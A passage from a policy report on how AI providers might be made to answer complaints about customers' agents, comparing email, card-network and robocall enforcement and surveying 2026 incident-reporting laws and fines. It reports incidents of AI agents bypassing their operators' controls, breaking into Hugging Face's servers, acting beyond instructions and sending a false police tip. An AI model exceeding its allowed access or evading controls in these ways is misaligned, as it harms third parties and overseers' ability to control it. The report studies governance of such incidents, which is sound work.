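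Google says that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, that senders sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders began following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures. If the 65% and 265 billion figures cover the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

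These are large changes, but Google both set the rules and published the results. There appears to be no independent academic measurement. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024, which fits Google's account. Valimail sells email authentication, so it benefits if people think the rules matter, but the records are public and anyone could check the count. Some of those domains would probably have added the records anyway. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that unauthenticated mail had also fallen by 75% after an earlier, looser Google requirement. The same kind of pressure may have worked twice, or senders may already have been improving for other reasons.

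None of Google's three figures shows whether people received less unwanted mail. Authenticated mail can still be unwanted, whether it comes from a legitimate shop or from a spammer using its own domain. The limit on spam complaints addresses unwanted mail more directly, but Google's figures do not include complaint rates. In a survey by Mailgun, an email company, 37% of senders were not familiar with the rules, though most bulk senders knew about them.

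The complaint limit may still be the most useful part for AI agents. Gmail counts the complaints itself, so it does not need the sender's cooperation, and it compares them with the volume of mail, so a large sender does not look worse just because it sends more. A marketplace that could identify each agent's provider might similarly count complaints per million requests.

### Card networks and sellers of illicit goods

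Around 2010, much of the world's spam advertised counterfeit medicines and pirated software. The sellers depended on card payments, which supplied more than 95% of revenue at one large online pharmacy. To accept cards, a seller needs an account with a bank that belongs to Visa's or Mastercard's network. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied what happened when the card networks pressured those banks.

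Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. It classed online pharmacies as high-risk, required banks that took on such merchants to have at least $100 million in equity capital, and raised its fines. By then a White House office had helped the card networks and brand owners agree on a faster complaint procedure:

1. A brand owner, such as a software company, buys its own product from a suspicious shop and gives the evidence to the card network.
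2. The network uses the payment record to identify the shop's bank.
3. The network tells the bank to fix the problem. Repeated violations bring larger fines, and a bank that still does not comply can lose its right to serve merchants.

The bank has a strong reason to close the account, and the seller can lose a lot of money when it does. Banks commonly hold back about 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller that leaves may forfeit this money, which can often exceed $1 million. A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars.

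McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes, each of which supplied many websites, for about two years. They made 429 successful purchases through 30 banks and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the programme's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

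| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints seem to have driven sellers away from their banks, but not always out of business. Medicine sellers mostly found another bank, and were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, although that result is based on only six accounts. Other evidence supports the result. One programme told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing until it found a new way to take payments, and soon afterwards someone wrote on an underground forum that all such programmes had closed.

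McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because one large software company complained about every programme and targeted each new account. A bank could expect trouble from any of these sellers, so it had no reason to accept one that another bank had dropped. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable.

Other events may explain part of the result. A Latvian bank that served several software programmes collapsed the same month the campaign began. Visa's new rules had already made accounts harder to get, and some purchases may have failed only because sellers had learned to spot investigators. The study also covers only Visa payments.

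Sellers found ways round the pressure. In 2010, close to 90% of the medicine payments carried the correct category code. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70% had a false one, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, which also put off real customers. Two programmes that sold pirated software kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products. They went on selling pirated copies of other companies' software, because only a brand's owner could complain about that brand.

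### Publishing who sends the most spam

Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues tested whether publicity alone would make organisations act. Most spam comes from computers that criminals have infected, often without the owner's knowledge. An organisation that sends a lot of spam probably has weak security, but the spam mostly bothers people outside the organisation.

He, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, randomly divided 7,919 American organisations into three equal groups in 2014. The control group received nothing. Organisations in the second group received two private emails, in January and March, that reported how much spam they sent, how they ranked within their industry, and which of their internet addresses were responsible. Those in the third group received the same information and learned that anybody could look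 it up on a public website.

Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on average over the following six months. But among the quarter of organisations that had sent the most spam, those the researchers named publicly sent about 25% less than similar organisations in the control group. Private reports had no clear effect over the full period, though they may have helped briefly in the months when the emails went out. In *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, a university article about the published version of the study, Brooks puts the reduction from public reports at a third. The 2015 paper says in one place that the publicly named organisations in that top quarter sent "only about 30%" of the control group's spam, but its estimates imply about 75%.

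The website had only 2,370 visitors, and most came by direct links, probably from the emails. Few customers can have seen the ranking, so organisations may have reacted to the possibility that customers would see it. A ranking that journalists or large buyers used might have a stronger effect. The effect of the existing ranking might also fade as organisations discovered how few people read it.

*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness* (Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment on 1,262 firms in Asia, in places including Hong Kong, mainland China and Singapore. Half received up to three emails in 2017 and appeared on a public website. The analysis used 1,130 firms because some emails never arrived. Spam fell by about 13% on one of two measures and did not clearly change on the other. The effect faded somewhat, as the fall followed the first two emails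 and the third had no clear effect. Because the same firms received the emails and appeared on the website, the experiment cannot show how much the publicity added.

The Asian study also measured phishing websites, which imitate real businesses to steal passwords. Publicity had no overall effect on how many of these sites a firm hosted. The study found weak evidence of a reduction among ordinary firms, but none among internet and web-hosting companies. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that hosting companies had little reason to act because the phishing site's operator might be a paying customer. An ordinary firm loses no revenue by cleaning an infected computer.

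An AI provider is in the same position as the hosting company, so this result is a reason not to rely on publicity. The evidence is weak, however, because only 124 firms in the whole study hosted a phishing site in any month, and the study could easily have missed a real but modest effect.

### Which conditions hold for AI agents

| Case | Gatekeepers | How outsiders can detect failure | Where an offender can go |
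|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | A few browser makers | They inspect certificates and time the replies | Nowhere, if the main browsers all reject it |
| Bulk email | Google and Yahoo | The email service checks each message and counts complaints | Nowhere, if it needs to reach Gmail users |
| Payments | Two main card networks | They make a test purchase | Another bank, at a high cost |
| Spam rankings | None | They collect spam and trace its source | It loses no access, so it has no need to move |

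Pressure from business partners had the largest effects where a few companies controlled something the offender could not operate without. No company has that much control over AI agents, which can use another service when one blocks them. The companies that filter traffic for many websites come closest, and card networks have similar power over agents that buy things.

Gatekeepers also need to be able to carry out their threat. Google could drop Entrust because websites had many other certificate authorities to choose from. Businesses get most of their AI models from three providers, so a threat to block one of them is less believable. Large customers might explain why they need more time, as DigiCert's did when it revoked certificates late. Gradual penalties like Gmail's would be easier to impose on a very large provider than a block.

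Failures are harder to detect with AI agents than in any of these cases. Anybody can inspect a website's certificate, and a card payment can always be traced to a bank, but an unsigned request from an agent often does not reveal the agent's provider. Response times are easier to check, and the certificate rules make use of this by setting the same 24-hour limit for everyone. A reporter would find it harder to check whether the provider had stopped the customer, who might come back through a new account. The software company dealt with this by making more test purchases and complaining again.

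When customers can easily switch providers, a provider has more reason to protect its agents' access to popular sites. But a suspended customer can also move to a rival, as the medicine sellers moved to other banks. The software campaign suggests that services should apply the same conditions to every provider and follow up when a suspended customer reappears.

The payments case also shows why it matters who may complain. Pirates kept their accounts by dropping the products of the one company that had organised complaints. If AI providers answered only large platforms, an agent could similarly keep flooding small websites. The certificate rules avoid this by requiring the authority to reply within 24 hours to anyone who reports a problem, whether or not they do business with it.

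### The objection to private rules

These methods let a few private companies make rules for everyone else. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2022) states that its rules are "not mandatory" for certificate authorities until others adopt and enforce them. Browsers do enforce them, so in practice authorities have to comply. Google has no public mandate to decide which authorities the web should trust, or to set 0.3% as the acceptable level of spam complaints. A mistaken decision could ruin a business, and small companies are the least able to contest one.

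Defenders of the certificate system can reply that it has some of the safeguards of a public process. Certificate authorities help write the rules. The evidence against Entrust was public, Mozilla gave it a chance to present a plan, and Google published its reasons and gave more than four months' notice. Businesses that disagreed could still set their own computers to trust Entrust's certificates. A gatekeeper can also fairly claim the right to decide what it shows its own users, who would suffer from other companies' carelessness if it did nothing.

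This reply is fairly convincing for certificates but weaker for email. Google and Yahoo announced the email terms themselves, although they based the authentication rules on established practice. In the payments case, the government helped arrange the procedure without passing a law, so a public authority was involved but the card networks and brand owners still made the decisions.

The objection is more serious for AI agents because some likely gatekeepers also sell AI. Google runs Chrome and Gmail and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has already blocked rivals' shopping agents from its store. The certificate procedure, with its published deadlines, public incident records and notice before a ban, would be a good model for such companies. But Google decided whether Entrust's improvements were good enough, and an AI provider would have reason to want someone other than a competitor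 to make that decision.

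## What do voluntary schemes and laws now ask of AI providers?

Private companies with the power to discipline AI providers often compete with them, which is a reason to want public rules as well. By December 2026 there were many rules about AI incidents, but most of them only require companies to report to officials. A provider can send a regulator a perfect report and still ignore the stranger its agent harmed, because these are separate duties. In the price monitor example, four different duties might apply:

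- Reporting to a government means telling officials about the incident. This may help them spot a pattern, but it does not stop the flood.
- Notifying affected parties means telling the API company whose agent caused the trouble and what it did.
- Acting on outsiders' reports means reading the API company's complaint, checking it and dealing with the account.
- Being able to halt an agent means having the technical means and the authority to stop it once somebody decides to.

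| Rule | Duties | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE proposal | Notify affected parties; report to a private exchange | Unauthorised access to others' systems, breach of confidential data, some near misses | Affected parties as soon as possible; exchange in 4 business days; public report in 30 days where appropriate; update in 90 | None | Draft |
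| US agencies' incident practices | All four, as advice | Significant uninstructed actions that break an operator's controls; near misses | Rapid containment | None | Published October 2026 |
| Paris Call | Share alerts | Serious incidents | None | None | Signed November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Report to government; be able to halt | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in the gravest cases | For most provider duties, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Reporting since August 2026; other requirements from December 2027 |
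| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Report to government | Serious incidents | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Report to government | Mainly injury, death or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
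| New York's RAISE Act | Report to government | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Report to government; act on outsiders' reports; suspend users | Unlawful content or use; complaints from the public | Promptly, within a time limit the provider publishes | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases, under the Cybersecurity Law | In force since August 2023 |
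| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Monitor and respond to incidents; report on this to government | Applies to very large models | None fixed | 30 million won | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
| White House task force's demand | Report to government; remedy harm | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | None stated | Process still in design |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | None of the four directly | Applies to organisations that use agents | Standards within a year of enactment | Possible loss of federal contracts | Bill in Congress |

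### Voluntary schemes

A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an incident if an AI system accessed another party's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses and keep the prompts, tool calls, credentials and other evidence. The exchange would look for recurring failures and recommend shared security controls.

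A company would have to report even if it had believed its agent was working in a simulation, as Anthropic did before its models broke into real systems. SAFE would also help victims like Hugging Face, because members would have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible. SAFE would do less for the API company, because the price monitor uses an API that is open to it and takes nothing confidential, so the flood would probably not count as an incident.

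Members would face no fine for ignoring these commitments and get no safe harbour for what they disclosed in keeping them. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but supporting a draft requires almost nothing of a company. The Open Secure AI Alliance's own page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presents SAFE as a request for comments. A better test of members' support will come when one has to publish an embarrassing report within 30 days.

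The US government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) have published advice that covers more of the four duties, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

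The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent breaches its operator's limits through significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that nobody told it to take. An incident can count even if it harms nobody outside the organisation. Actions directed by an attacker do not count as uninstructed, so the definition excludes the espionage campaign and the Mexican intrusions described earlier, where people told the agents what to attack. It probably also excludes the price monitor, because resending failed queries broke no limit that the retailer had set.

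Some of the practices would help a stranger anyway. They advise organisations to:

- create a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents;
- build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly;
- write down in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios, and automate the response where possible;
- coordinate with affected parties after an incident.

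A provider could use the same channel for complaints about customers' agents. But a channel does not guarantee a reply, and it is not yet clear who should respond when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

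The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text sets no deadlines, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

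### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting routes, and an incident involving an ordinary customer's agent may fit neither. The first is for high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. For example, an agent that checks the price of garden chairs is not high-risk.

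A provider may have to report the failure of a high-risk system before that system has to meet the Act's standards for logging or human oversight. The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems has applied since 2 August 2026, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain. But the EU has postponed the main requirements until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

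The second route is for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how. Signatories have two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duty and must show another way of meeting it.

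The Code comes close to requiring a complaints channel, because it asks signatories to make it easier for users and other third parties to report serious incidents. But an API being slow for one afternoon is unlikely to count as a serious incident, so a provider could follow the Code and still ignore the API company's complaint.

When one company supplies both the agent and its model, the reports go to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. The price monitor's case is more complicated because the retailer built the agent on another company's model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what the model's provider, the system's builder and the user each know. A duty to disclose works poorly if the company that has it lacks the facts.

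### China and South Korea

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require any company that offers such a service to the public to provide an easy way to complain, publish its procedure and time limits, handle complaints promptly and tell people the result. The European and American laws in the table don't include this duty. If a company finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must warn, restrict or suspend the user, keep records and report to the authorities.

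These are the steps the API company needs. However, the measures mostly concern what a model generates, and it is unclear whether they cover complaints about excessive traffic. They also serve political censorship, so a quick response to a complaint in China may mean removing lawful criticism rather than fixing a faulty agent. Another country could adopt the published time limits without the list of forbidden content.

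Separate Chinese rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident on their own networks. If an agent broke into another company's network, any duty to report would fall on that company rather than on the agent's provider, which might not know about the break-in.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies with very large models to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the government. A company that disobeys a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

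### American states and Washington

California's SB 53 requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The office must also accept reports from the public, but the law does not require the AI company to act on them. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but its deadline is usually 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred.

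Federal policy is less settled. After Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live government website, a White House task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. Its remit includes breaches and hacks as well as agents that exceed their instructions.

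This demand seems to have no statutory basis, and the task force has announced no penalty, but AI companies still have reason to comply. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government did not publish the order or state its legal basis. A government with this kind of leverage may get a prompt answer even when companies have no formal duty to give one. But companies cannot tell in advance what would satisfy officials, and a small API company cannot threaten AI companies in a comparable way.

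Several bills would create clearer rules. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed in 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards on evaluating agents, checking their actions and keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Organisations would keep an up-to-date, machine-readable inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies that bid for federal contracts to meet them.

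The inventory could help the retailer find the agent behind a flood, but the bill's main provisions wouldn't require the provider to look for that agent. A separate Senate bill would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to examine the companies that sell agents. Those bodies could in principle check how a company handles complaints. Axios reports that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

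### How the rules treated the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents bypassed the company's controls and ran code on another company's servers. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

This follows from the law's definitions. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody gets hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent could steal data from dozens of companies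 without meeting any of these criteria.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill covered cases in which a model acted without a request from its user, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers could have disputed whether the July break-in met that condition, but the bill did not require an injury. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

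OpenAI notified EU authorities about the intrusion. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The notice also didn't help Hugging Face, which had already contained the intrusion.

Other rules would have produced different results:

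- Under the American agencies' definition, the trouble in late May would already have been a control incident, because agents had reached the internet against the rules. This was about six weeks before the break-in.
- If SAFE had existed and its clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the first confidential report would have been due on 24 July and a preliminary public report on 19 August. OpenAI identified itself publicly on 21 July but published its technical report on 26 August.
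- An exchange like SAFE might also have shortened the search for the source, if Hugging Face had sent it the name of the OpenAI server it had found and OpenAI had checked for a match.

A reporting deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident, so it does little to speed up discovery. An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Hoefer writes that the company detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. The company might have met a 15-day deadline, yet the police complained of a delay of about two months. A strict deadline could even discourage a company from looking hard for incidents. One reason to pair reporting deadlines with a duty to accept complaints is that a company can't put off learning about an incident if outsiders can report it and get proof of delivery.

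Officials eventually turned to general laws to address conduct that SB 53 had missed. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* says that on 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI it might have broken laws including those on consumer protection and privacy. Alabama's attorney general demanded documents on 20 August, and California's did the same on 30 September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

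California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The attorney general also accused OpenAI of making agents without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring" (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The lawsuit is a warning to other providers that an incident below the reporting threshold can still be expensive. But state lawyers took almost four months to sue over one of the industry's most famous incidents, and they are unlikely to sue over a smaller one, such as a flooded API.

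### The power to halt an agent

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an agent. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar, but the EU has postponed this requirement. A South Korean law on digital services provides for an "emergency shutdown". In the United States, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. That power would suit a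 national emergency, but the department would be unlikely to use it for something as minor as stopping a price monitor.

Perez also examined about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, using language models from two laboratories to classify them. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody had stopped the AI. Where somebody could have stopped it, the models classified what had been missing as mostly the technical means for agents, and mostly legal authority or an institution to use it for economic and social harms. These are judgements about events that did not happen, so they deserve some caution, but they suggest that a law that only gave officials the power to order a stop would often fail with agents.

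Cutting off the price monitor's model, for example, might not stop its script. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where somebody could halt it, and an emergency power to order infrastructure companies to intervene. Here, the provider would have to be able to cut off the model, the retailer to end the script, and the hosting company to disconnect the server. Each would also need to know when the others had acted, or the flood might resume as soon as one restored service.

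### GovAI's proposals and the case against wider duties

GovAI's brief argues that current rules do not reliably lead to incidents being discovered, investigated or used to improve safety across the industry. The public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and their victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief makes seven recommendations:

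1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
5. Specify which data developers have to preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

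Better attribution and data preservation would help the API company most. The seven recommendations are meant mainly to help governments and developers learn from serious failures. None requires a provider to answer complaints, so a provider could adopt all seven and still leave ordinary complaints unread.

Companies can reasonably object to writing more candid reports because, as Hoefer points out, plaintiffs and prosecutors could use them too. OpenAI published a detailed account in August and faced a lawsuit from California in November. Another company might conclude that it should publish less. A safe harbour could reduce this fear, but it would also weaken the incentive to prevent harm if it protected the company from claims over the harm itself. Legislators could avoid this by barring only the use of the report in court, leaving the victim free to prove the case with other evidence.

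The number of reports is also a difficulty. Dempsey cites one account that puts recent incidents of misaligned behaviour in the tens of thousands. A regulator that received 20,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each would need roughly a dozen full-time staff just to read them. A large government could afford that, but proper investigations would take far longer, and Gardhouse and colleagues think governments already struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee agents. If a rule covered every near miss, regulators could overlook the few that mattered, so the rule would need a severity scale and a short form for minor cases.

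Some governments oppose wider duties on principle. Axios reports that American officials urged other G20 members to take a hands-off approach and avoid rules that could hinder profits or change how AI products work. New duties are also harder for small companies to meet because they have fewer lawyers. A large company can absorb costs that might keep a competitor out, so OpenAI's request for a stricter law in California is weaker evidence of concern for the public than it seems. SB 53 deals with the burden on small companies partly by reserving its fines for large developers.

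These objections apply less strongly to a duty to answer complaints. A provider can reply to a stranger without publishing its own failures, and the government doesn't have to read anything unless the stranger gets no answer. The provider bears the cost, which depends mainly on how much trouble its customers cause and how many false complaints it receives.

### How large a fine would have to be

A duty changes a provider's behaviour only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. The model of response effort described earlier gives a rough idea of the amounts, assuming that customers' agents would cause $500,000 of harm a month if nobody responded and that an analyst costs $10,000 a month.

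A provider that bears 20% of the harm hires 3.5 analysts. Each month, it pays about $35,000 for them and $50,000 for its share of the remaining harm, or $85,000 in total. If the law required 11.5 analysts, the best number for society, the provider would pay $115,000 for staff and $10,000 for harm, or $125,000 in total. Compliance would therefore cost it about $40,000 more a month.

If the regulator detects a breach with probability *p* in any month and imposes a fine *F*, a provider that disobeys expects to pay *pF* a month. It complies if *pF* is more than the extra cost of complying. If that cost is $40,000 a month and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine must exceed $40,000 / 0.05, or about $800,000.

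For any provider that would hire at least some analysts voluntarily, the extra monthly cost of compliance is

(*c*/*k*) × [ln(1/*s*) − (1 − *s*)],

where *c* is the monthly cost of an analyst, *k* is how effective each analyst is (0.2 here), and *s* is the share of harm the provider bears. The next table uses this formula.

| Share of harm the provider bears | Extra cost of compliance per month | Fine needed at 1% detection | At 5% | At 20% |
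|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $1.0 million | $190,000 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $4.0 million | $810,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $70,000 | $7.0 million | $1.4 million | $350,000 |

Fines and liability can partly replace each other. A provider that already pays for half the harm needs only a small fine, while one that pays for a tenth needs a fine seven times as large. A less ambitious duty would also require a much smaller fine. If the law required eight analysts instead of 11.5, the provider in the middle row would pay only about $16,000 a month extra to comply, and a fine of roughly $320,000 would be enough at 5% detection. Eight analysts would still avert 80% of the harm, compared with 50% without the duty.

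The American and European maximum fines mostly apply to companies that fail to report to officials or follow safety rules. None applies to a failure to answer an ordinary complaint. The comparison below shows how likely detection would have to be, for a provider that bears 20% of the harm, if legislators set the same maximum fines for failing to respond.

| Law | Maximum fine | Monthly chance of detection needed |
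|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At least €15 million (about $17 million) | 0.2% |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 1.3% |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | 3% |
| California's SB 53, and a first violation in New York | $1 million | 4% |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Not enough even if detection is certain |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be just enough at a 5% detection rate, but only if courts regularly imposed all of it. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a provider that left a few complaints unanswered would expect to pay much less. Even the full $1 million would be too little for a provider that bears only 10% of the harm.

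The fine needed also depends on the provider's size. If a provider had ten times as many customers and caused ten times as much harm, and each analyst could cover only a tenth as large a share of the traffic, compliance would cost about $400,000 a month. At 5% detection, the fine would then have to exceed $8 million, so a fixed cap of $1 million or $3 million would be too low. The EU's cap rises with revenue, so a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

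Legislators could also count each month of neglect as a separate violation. With a 5% monthly chance of detection, a breach continues for 20 months on average before the regulator notices. If the regulator could then fine the provider for each of those months, a little over $40,000 a month would be enough, provided the records still existed.

Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising fines. A regulator can't easily see how many analysts a provider employs or how hard they work, but complainants know when they sent a report and whether anyone replied. If letting them forward unanswered complaints to the regulator raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the necessary fine would fall from about $800,000 to $200,000. The provider might then send quick, empty replies, so the regulator would also have to check in a sample of cases whether the harm had stopped.

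## What happened when phone, internet and domain companies had to act on complaints?

Outside China, hardly any laws require AI providers to respond to complaints from people who aren't their customers. American phone companies have had to answer requests to trace suspicious calls since 2021, and companies that sell domain names have had to act on well-supported reports of abuse since 2024. Internet service providers in several countries have promised to deal with customers' infected computers. Like AI providers, these companies can limit the harm their customers do to others by cutting them off.

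### How a traceback follows a call

A robocall is an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Some are lawful, such as pharmacy reminders, but many are attempts at fraud, and the caller often fakes the number the recipient sees. A call usually passes through several phone companies, or carriers. Each carrier knows only which company handed it the call and where it sent the call next, so an investigator has to question them one by one, a process called a traceback.

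USTelecom, an American trade association, set up the Industry Traceback Group in 2015 to run tracebacks. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes the procedure (the FCC is the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies):

1. The group receives an example of a suspicious call from a credible source. YouMail, a call-blocking app, passes on voicemails that its users have flagged.
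2. Staff decide whether the call looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and whether it is worth tracing.
3. They ask the recipient's carrier which company handed it the call. The carrier checks its records and enters the answer in an online portal.
4. They put the same question to that company, and continue until they reach the carrier whose customer made the call or a carrier that does not answer.
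5. The originating carrier can warn the customer or close the account. The group may also refer the case to the FCC or another agency.

A victim doesn't have to work out which carrier to contact. The API company in the price-monitor example could use a similar service, since it cannot tell which AI provider to write to. The group's initial check also means carriers don't have to judge every complaint themselves.

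### From a request to a legal duty

In the early years, carriers could choose whether to help trace spoofed robocalls. In November 2018 the FCC wrote to eight that were not helping, but it could only urge them to join, according to Orrick's *FCC urges voice providers to participate in spoofed robocalls “traceback” program* (2018).

Even so, tracebacks rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to about 110 in 2019, and the time for each fell from weeks to days, according to the Industry Traceback Group's *2019 Progress Report* (2020). The main reason for the improvement was the portal, which ZipDX, a small telecoms company, had built and let the group use for free. The group also got better at contacting carriers that were not members, and fewer American carriers ignored it.

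The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, required the FCC to register a single official traceback body. The FCC chose the existing group. The FCC then required carriers to respond to traceback requests "in a timely manner" from May 2021, and within 24 hours from 8 January 2024.

| Year | Duty to respond | Tracebacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | About 20 |
| 2019 | None | About 110 |
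| 2020 | FCC adopts a duty late in the year | About 215 |
| 2023 | Timely response | About 360 |
| 2024 | Response within 24 hours | About 420 |

The last two rows include live scam calls, which the group did not specifically trace in its early years. It traced about 300 robocalls a month in both 2023 and 2024, so the 24-hour rule did not increase that number.

Most of the gain in speed also came before the duty took effect. By 2020 a traceback took about four days on average, less than half as long as the year before, according to the Industry Traceback Group's *Combatting Illegal Robocalls* (2021). Many carriers regularly replied within 30 minutes. But carriers knew during this period that a law was coming or had just passed, and 12 large ones had promised state attorneys general in August 2019 to answer promptly. The voluntary scheme may have worked partly because carriers expected it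 to become mandatory.

A duty matters most for carriers that would rather not answer. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) told the FCC how these carriers had behaved before and after the 24-hour rule:

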